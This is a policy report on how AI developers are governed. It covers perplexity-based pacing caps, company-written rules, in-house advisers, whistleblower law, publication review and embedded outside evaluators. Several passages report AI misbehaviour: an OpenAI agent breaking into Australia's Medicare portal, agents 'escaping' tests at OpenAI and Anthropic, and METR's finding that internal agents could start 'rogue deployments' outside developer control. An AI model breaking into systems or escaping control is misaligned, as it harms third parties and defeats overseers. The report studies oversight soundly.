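Outside researchers found the idea more useful than one might expect from Kaplan's table. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported it as one part of a larger scheme, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. As a simple example of cheating, they described a model that never produced the letter "Z", which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but would need access to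 the training data and code to catch subtler ones.

They also worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied, so progress could jump if someone lifted or broke it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists the same incentive among the problems with Pachocki's idea.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it applies directly to them, especially since a cap would make companies work harder on everything it didn't cover.

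Each company proposed rules close to what it was already doing. OpenAI had begun publishing its perplexity, while Anthropic had adopted embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait before using new models to help build others. Companies understand best the methods they have tried, so these proposals are not necessarily cynical. An official or a rival's adviser should still ask which models each measure would have stopped over the past two years, and who developed them.

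Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for a law stricter than the company's own practice. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic could adopt the longer wait today, but a law would make its competitors wait too.

### Whether companies should write the rules

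The best argument for company-written rules is that companies can update them quickly as AI changes. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Congress may take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in five months, while California and New York were still using a number from 2023. Companies can also pay for expertise. Hassabis wants industry to fund most of a standards body because large-scale testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the federal testing centre has enough of either.

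Opponents fear that companies will judge their own conduct too leniently. The most damaging example involves OpenAI, which learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It notified the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, according to Görgen, and days later left the case off the list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol. The omission may have been a mistake, but OpenAI is helping to design the body that would write the industry's incident-reporting rules.

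Even honest claims can be impossible to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it postponed, and that only the company decides when its safety work is complete. The article accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where the legal risk of making a false statement made the claim more believable than the company's word alone.

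A company's commercial position also affects which rules it finds reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. A common limit on the pace of development could preserve that lead even if Amodei's concern is sincere. A weak standard that displaced state laws might suit less cautious companies better than no standard.

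Amodei does not think self-regulation is enough. He wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval. Leaving states free to go further would reduce the danger of entrenchment, because a state could correct a weak federal law without waiting for Congress.

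Speed and expertise matter most for technical details, such as which tests to run on a new model. They are much weaker reasons to let companies decide who receives an incident report or who can impose a fine, since governments have decided both in other industries for decades. Company engineers could draft the tests while a public body approves them, receives the results and punishes false reports, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. In-house staff who draft such a standard can also give each numerical threshold an expiry date, so that one like 10^26 operations would lapse unless someone showed that it still covered the right models.

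## Getting advice heard, objecting and leaving

Policy staff can draft a good clause, but someone with the authority to adopt it has to agree. Researchers have published little on how often that happens at AI developers. The closest evidence comes from people in similar jobs, mainly privacy officers and responsible-AI staff (who look for bias and other harms in a company's AI products). They also had to persuade colleagues who were free to ignore them.

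### When in-house advisers gain power

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current and former AI ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Both studies found some interviewees through referrals, so they are better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how common those obstacles are.

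#### An outside threat

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described their organisations as reactive. Bad press was the most common reason to act, and legal compliance was another. Some staff openly used the threat of bad press, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. An adviser can therefore gain influence from the possibility that a journalist or regulator will act.

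Privacy officers benefited in a similar way. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* traces stronger privacy protection in US companies partly to the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection agency), advocates, customers and the press. The two Berkeley professors later extended their research to five countries and more than 100 interviews. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that privacy officers had strategic roles at leading American and German companies, but much less influence in France, where regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant.

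This suggests that a law gives in-house experts more power if it sets a goal and lets companies choose the method. But the same freedom lets a company judge its own conduct. Policy staff who want real protection as well as influence could support laws that leave the method flexible but require outsiders to check the results.

#### Access to senior people

At the leading companies in Bamberger and Mulligan's research, boards regularly discussed privacy. The head of privacy was a senior figure who dealt with outside regulators and advocates and turned their demands into company plans. But the researchers chose officers whose peers regarded them as leaders. Well-run companies may both give such officers access and protect privacy better, so the access may not be what causes the better protection.

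Their example of Yahoo has the same problem. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The law had not changed, but Yahoo had strengthened its privacy staff and started a human rights programme. The company had also faced lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing, so its executives may have had their own reasons to resist.

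Even friendly colleagues may do little without senior support. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Product staff also had targets for revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff struggled to describe their work in those terms. One interviewee was told early on that it would change everything to persuade the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a main company goal.

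#### A fixed place in the product process

Product managers controlled much of the time and money that ethics staff needed, and they resisted advice mainly when it threatened a launch date. Advisers who joined at the design stage could change a product's direction, but those who first saw the product after engineers had trained the model could usually ask only for hurried corrections or a delay. Frequent reorganisations made it harder to build relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

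Some ethics staff succeeded by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This works when making a product safer also makes it better, but not when the right advice is to leave AI out of it. For such cases, participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted a veto that nobody could overrule, available at levels from individual employees to outside investors. They did not explain how a company would correct a mistaken veto.

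### When a procedure satisfies a court but changes little

A permanent committee or complaints process may protect the company more than the public. The strongest evidence comes from US employment law. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination, roughly every fiftieth relevant case from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of company policy, office and procedure.

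The researchers looked for what they call deference, where a judge treats a procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without seriously examining whether it works. In one case they describe, the procedure required an employee to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still counted the procedure in the employer's favour.

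Employees were much less likely to win when judges deferred to a procedure. In the statistical model, each procedure to which a judge deferred had a coefficient of about −1.1, which multiplies the employee's odds of winning anything by e^−1.1, or about one third. Employees won at least something in 43% of cases, and one such procedure would reduce a 43% chance to about 20%. Deference hurt employees almost as much as a judge's finding, after examination, that a procedure was adequate.

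*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) had already found in the same sample that deference became more common over time, appearing in about a third of opinions by the late 1990s. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who generally favoured employees more.

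No comparable study exists for AI developers, but after an accident, a developer could cite its safety committee and published framework in its defense. A judge who did not ask how often the committee had changed a decision would reward the company just for having a committee. An adviser can use this legal benefit to win approval for a committee, but the benefit gives executives little reason to make the committee effective.

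Specific targets may help. Earlier research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that employers promoted more women and minority managers when they were held accountable for meeting goals and timetables, while diversity training had little effect. A policy team could ask a safety committee to record each case it reviews, the change it requests and what the company does.

### Facebook's policy staff and content enforcement

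Advisers can also use their access and fixed role to weaken safeguards. Joel Kaplan, who ran Facebook's lobbying and government relations, also oversaw the teams that wrote and enforced its content rules, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power*. Policy staff joined reviews of sensitive moderation decisions and major news feed changes, where they could raise political concerns.

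A data scientist at the company criticised the arrangement in a December 2020 memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, saying that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. Business Insider quoted a presentation from that month in which a data scientist said it was standard practice to consult Public Policy on any significant change.

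BuzzFeed News reported that Kaplan's team had obstructed moderation decisions, delayed products and intervened for popular conservative figures who had broken Facebook's rules. Its report drew on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees. Gizmodo reported another case, in which public relations and policy staff apparently stopped a proposal to reduce the amount of highly partisan content users saw.

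Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone denied that one executive dominated such decisions and said that people from many teams contributed to them. Meta's *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook* describes a similar process, in which staff reviewing a public figure's posts get input from several teams and consider the context, how others perceive the posts and the consequences of each possible response.

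That reply has some merit, because a neutral rule can affect one party's supporters more than another's, and it is reasonable to ask why before the company enforces it. The leaked documents also come largely from critics and do not show what share of decisions policy staff changed. Mark Zuckerberg had the final say, so some of the decisions may reflect his views more than Kaplan's.

The reporting line is harder to defend because it gave an executive who needed good relations with politicians authority over the staff who enforced rules against them. Some of Facebook's directors wanted to formally exclude political considerations, according to a September 2020 memo described in The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*. The memo's author asked for a "firewall" around the moderation teams.

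An AI developer would face the same conflict if its government affairs staff wanted to relax a usage rule for a friendly agency, or to delay releasing an embarrassing test result until after a vote. The company could let the staff comment in writing but give the decision to someone who does not report to their boss.

### Six ways to object

An adviser who disagrees with a decision has several options, and the later ones in this table are generally harder to reverse.

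| Step | Protection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written objection | A dated record; legal protection only for some subjects | Colleagues see the adviser as an obstacle |
| Escalation to a senior executive or a hotline | California requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous channel | A worse relationship with the adviser's manager; weak anonymity in a small team |
| Contact with the board | Directors must receive reports from that channel at least quarterly | The company treats a direct approach as a breach of procedure |
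| Disclosure to a regulator | The strongest legal protection | The subject or the adviser's job falls outside the law |
| Public statement | Little in the United States; conditional protection in the EU | Dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidential information |
| Resignation | Freedom from the employer's instructions, but not from confidentiality | Loss of access, income and perhaps unvested shares |

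It is usually worth objecting in writing first, because this takes little effort and can still change the decision. The objection should state the evidence, the change the adviser wants and the date by which they need a reply. If it fails, the record will help a director or regulator see what the company knew.

Going directly to the board carries more risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in 2024 that the company had given him a formal warning after he sent directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI later dismissed him, saying he had leaked information, and denied that his concerns were the reason. An adviser can reduce this risk by asking in advance which directors staff may contact and how.

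#### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 offers the protection most specific to AI. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

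The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who drafts the safety framework probably qualifies, but a lobbyist who sees the same evidence may not. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking. Neither law protects an adviser who simply thinks a lawful launch is unwise, which is probably the more common kind of disagreement.

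US securities law can fill part of the gap. It protects people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees of listed companies, such as Alphabet and, since November 2026, Anthropic, are also protected when they report suspected shareholder fraud internally. A safety concern could qualify if the company had misled investors about it. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or when the danger to the public is imminent.

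#### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The letter came weeks after reports that OpenAI had threatened to take vested shares from departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI had dropped the threat by the time the letter appeared.

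The letter asked companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who publish risk-related confidential information after other channels fail

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed rigorous debate. SB 53 later required the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but it does not include the fourth request. Companies have a serious argument against that request, because one employee could misjudge a risk and reveal information that helps an attacker or a competitor. An independent expert body could have checked the employee's judgement before publication.

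Staff who handle documents carelessly also give the company a separate reason to dismiss them. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It is unclear whether they were trying to expose a danger. Anyone considering a disclosure should consult an independent lawyer before copying anything, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

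### Publication review

Many policy researchers need approval before they publish, even on subjects that involve no secrets. Developers have legitimate reasons to review drafts, such as protecting security and keeping unreleased products confidential. Review can also delay or soften findings that are bad for business.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for more capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some restrictions were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules.

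Brundage also said he left because he wanted to be, and appear, less biased, and because he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He said his reasons were difficult to rank, so his account does not support the claim that OpenAI drove him out by censoring him. It shows how a fairly senior adviser can lose a platform even when no one has rejected a particular argument.

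WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team that year amid concerns that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss difficult subjects but also had to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was putting AI into the world.

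Kwon's position is reasonable if it means adding solutions to a study of job losses. It is a problem if researchers must wait to publish their findings until the company has a solution. Outsiders would need to compare the drafts with the published papers to know which happened.

Dean Ball negotiated the right to publish without approval before he joined Kwon's organisation at OpenAI in 2026. The right covers his newsletter, his X account and a forthcoming book, and he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he would not have taken the job without it. He also kept control of his tone, though he expected to write differently as an employee. The post describes these terms but does not quote a contract, so it is unclear what Ball could do if OpenAI later objected to an article.

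Few applicants have Ball's reputation or bargaining power. A junior researcher could still ask for a written list of permitted reasons for blocking a paper, a deadline for review and an appeal to someone outside the communications and government affairs teams. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the researcher could publish. These terms would let the company protect real secrets but make it harder to suppress a paper by delaying its review.

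### What happened to dissolved teams and their work

When Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved his AGI Readiness team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) The team's economic researchers had recently moved out and were to work under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other members joined various teams, and Brundage arranged for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam.

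Some people did not stay long. One policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that the company no longer seemed to have a place for that kind of work. The complaints about economic research came about a year after that group changed managers, but the public accounts do not establish that the old reporting line would have protected the researchers.

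OpenAI then disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, calling it a routine reorganisation. The projects that had come from AGI Readiness had now lost their team twice in about 16 months. Achiam became chief futurist and has since left the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, also left after less than a year. Work done by only one person is especially easy to end, because the company can simply not replace them.

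The external testing and system cards that Brundage's teams helped start have survived as part of the launch routine. General advice on readiness had no launch deadline, and no customer was waiting for it.

#### David Robinson's resignation

Resignations by AI safety staff were common enough by October 2026 that David Robinson called his own something of a cliché. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in February. Robinson's case is unusually informative because he had worked on both policy and launches. He joined OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning and moved to the Safety Systems team in 2024, according to Mint. There he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework.

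Robinson's stated reason was the company's culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relied on releasing systems, finding problems and then improving safeguards. He wrote that this approach guaranteed periodic failures, which were growing as models became more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with backup protections and slower planning. He also called for AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

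OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and was emerging from an 11-day pause. Those decisions are evidence that it sometimes slows down, but they don't fully answer Robinson's broader criticism, because both followed failures or poor test results from systems OpenAI had already built.

The coverage does not identify a launch on which executives overruled Robinson, so his resignation is better evidence of how he judged the culture than of a particular ignored warning. The three safety researchers were dismissed at about the same time, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection. Robinson said he had hired a public relations firm but that the decision to speak was his own. Hiring the firm shows preparation and does not weaken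 his argument.

Much of Robinson's work will probably continue. California now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on one author. But a new writer could meet the legal requirements with a much less candid report. Robinson's successor will have more influence if the company grants the right to see all relevant test results and to record unresolved disagreements in the published report.

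### Whether to move advisers into product teams

OpenAI has moved some of its safety work closer to the people who build its models. The case for doing the same with policy staff is strong. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project early, and a distant team often hears about a decision only once it is hard to change.

Mulligan and Bamberger, in *The Modern Privacy Function*, similarly found that everyday privacy work in US federal agencies required the trust of colleagues and early access to projects. One interviewee said that a totally independent person could not "get in the tent". Waldman (2018), who builds on their research, argues that the engineers who design products must prioritize privacy because they make many of the important choices.

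The objection to embedding advisers is that they may come to depend on the people whose work they should check. Tom's Guide points out that a separate safety team can act as a counterweight when caution conflicts with a launch. If the manager responsible for the launch also decides the adviser's promotion, an adviser who objects risks their own promotion. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who left a job partly because he expected to have to deliver bad news just before launches, with no protection.

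Robinson's move from policy planning to Safety Systems gave him a part in every major launch and in the framework that governed them. He still concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. His experience is only one case, but it suggests that a role in the launch process gives an adviser more influence over how a company releases a model than over how fast it builds the next one.

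The leading companies Bamberger and Mulligan studied had both trained staff in business units and a senior privacy chief with access to the board. An AI developer could copy this by letting product teams direct an adviser's daily work while an executive outside those teams sets the adviser's pay and hears any objections. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a law requiring companies to appoint a privacy chief would achieve this on its own, since a company can fill the post without giving the person in it early access to anything.

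## Getting change from outside the company

Outsiders have several times changed how AI developers govern themselves, usually when a developer needed something from them or feared losing something, such as official approval, recruits or its reputation for being careful. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, partly because its nonprofit origins give state officials unusual authority over it.

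### The non-disparagement terms of May 2024

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, refused and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied a day later that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. He said that he had not known about the clause and that colleagues had already begun to rewrite the exit papers. On 22 May Vox published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The next day OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

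The reversal took six days, although Vox had no legal power over OpenAI. The company was competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere, and two of its best-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised and accepted blame for how long it took to catch the clause. Lawyers and human resources staff probably did the practical work, since it consisted of new exit papers and letters to former employees.

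If Altman's account is right, insiders had found the problem about a month before Vox's report. But new exit papers would have helped only people who left later. The publicity probably explains why OpenAI also released those who had already signed the old ones. Former staff still have to keep the company's secrets, but the release has made it safer for them to criticise OpenAI.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

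Former employees were prominent in the next campaign, which opposed OpenAI's December 2024 plan to remove its business from nonprofit control. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a charity working on health care, education and science. In April 2025, a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former staff, law professors and Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

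The two officials had strong leverage over OpenAI. As the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI was also short of time, because SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

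OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware had opened its review seven months earlier and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, so the campaigners were not solely responsible for the change. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in talks with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The coalition probably helped by supplying legal arguments and showing officials that a weak settlement would attract criticism.

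Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

| Subject | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | At best, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors consider only the mission |
| Nonprofit's control | A minority shareholder's rights | Approval of safety decisions and sole right to appoint directors |
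| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none over the business | Regular meetings and enforceable terms |
| Nonprofit's stake | Roughly 9–19%, by the coalition's estimate | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Control of AGI | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit |

#### What the states can enforce

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) turns these concessions into duties:

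- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year.
- The foundation pays for experts the attorney general hires to review the transactions that require notice.
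- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Renny Hwang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel, signed the settlement for the company. Its chief compliance officer has to help teach directors who sit on both boards about their separate duties. Lawyers and compliance staff therefore carry out much of the settlement, although policy staff may well prepare material for the quarterly meetings.

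The terms have limits. Part of the safety committee's authority comes from an unpublished board document, which the coalition could not see. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The right to extra shares also rewards the foundation for fast growth, even though its committee is supposed to be willing to stop a release.

OpenAI's mission overrides shareholders' interests only in safety and security decisions, and the coalition regretted that the rule did not clearly extend to lobbying. This matters to policy staff because the directors may still weigh profit when the company decides which AI laws to oppose.

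Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because it had never imposed its values on the business. He was criticizing how the directors behave, which the agreement can influence only indirectly. But one term is easy to check: by 28 October 2026, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

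### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI sent them while the states were finishing their review, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53.

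Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode. That justifies questions about money from Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to demand messages about a state bill that had little to do with his claims.

The tactic also provoked dissent inside the company. Joshua Achiam, then head of Mission Alignment, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by commenting. OpenAI disbanded his team four months later, but no public evidence connects the two events.

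The subpoenas did not prevent the settlement, which the attorneys general announced the same month, but they took up small organisations' time and left them with legal fees. Other groups may have decided to keep quiet, but that would be hard to observe.

### What public scorecards have moved

Scorecards give advocates an easier way to apply pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025, Anthropic came first with a C+ and Meta received a D. Their grades were unchanged in December, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each risen by a third of a letter grade. No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

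Of the problems that outsiders point out, companies seem most likely to fix a missing document. The July index praised OpenAI for being the only company to publish its full whistleblowing policy, but noted that it did so after journalists, who helped bring about the change, had reported on its non-disparagement terms.

xAI provides another case. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, and the company published one in August. xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit, so the group may have affected only the timing.

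There is little evidence that a good score keeps a company from dropping a difficult commitment. Anthropic ranked first in both the institute's index and the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, yet it removed its general commitment to pause two months after the December index. Scorecards are more useful to an adviser as a list of documents that rivals have already published, because a company will find it hard to refuse a request for the same document.

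### Outside evaluators with employee-level access

Independent evaluators can see more than people who write scorecards, but until recently their access was brief. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave evaluators more private information and editorial independence than earlier projects. The evaluators concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs outside its developer's control, but could not make them very robust.

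After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit to investigate. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

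Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised employee-level access in September, have both started programmes, but only Anthropic's work with METR comes close to that promise.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
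| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring system | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

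#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners, unlike METR's staff, work for a public authority that can order changes.

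The negotiations were harder than the announcement suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before the announcement, METR published its own terms, asking for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Reuters had also reported on the dispute that week, and a source told it that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Publicity may have helped bring about the agreement, though Anthropic and METR could have been close to one anyway.

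#### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, in which Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI runs for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

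The main complaint is about evaluators' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes it hard for a worried employee to approach them in confidence.

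OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said evaluators would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some restrictions are sensible in a pilot, since an outsider with a wide view of the company could leak its secrets. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly distinguishes between welcoming a valuable voluntary programme and accepting it as what Altman promised.

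#### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

Developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators are more commercial. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a large consultancy. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A business has a reason to avoid offending a developer that might rehire or buy it, even if the business's researchers are honest.

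METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings about the company. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Organizations in Anthropic's middle tier have similar publication rights but less access, while those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

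Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets the company request redactions of confidential material, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company delay or weaken a criticism that rests mainly on what staff have seen.

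None of the published terms allows an evaluator to stop a training run or a release. A developer can also refuse access. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Refusing a request is riskier when it comes from a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

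The first major use of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, consulted a panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and the EU's AI Office then requested information from both companies. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected European businesses, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November.

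Formal proceedings have not begun. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Some earlier reports said an investigation had already started, but they were describing these requests.

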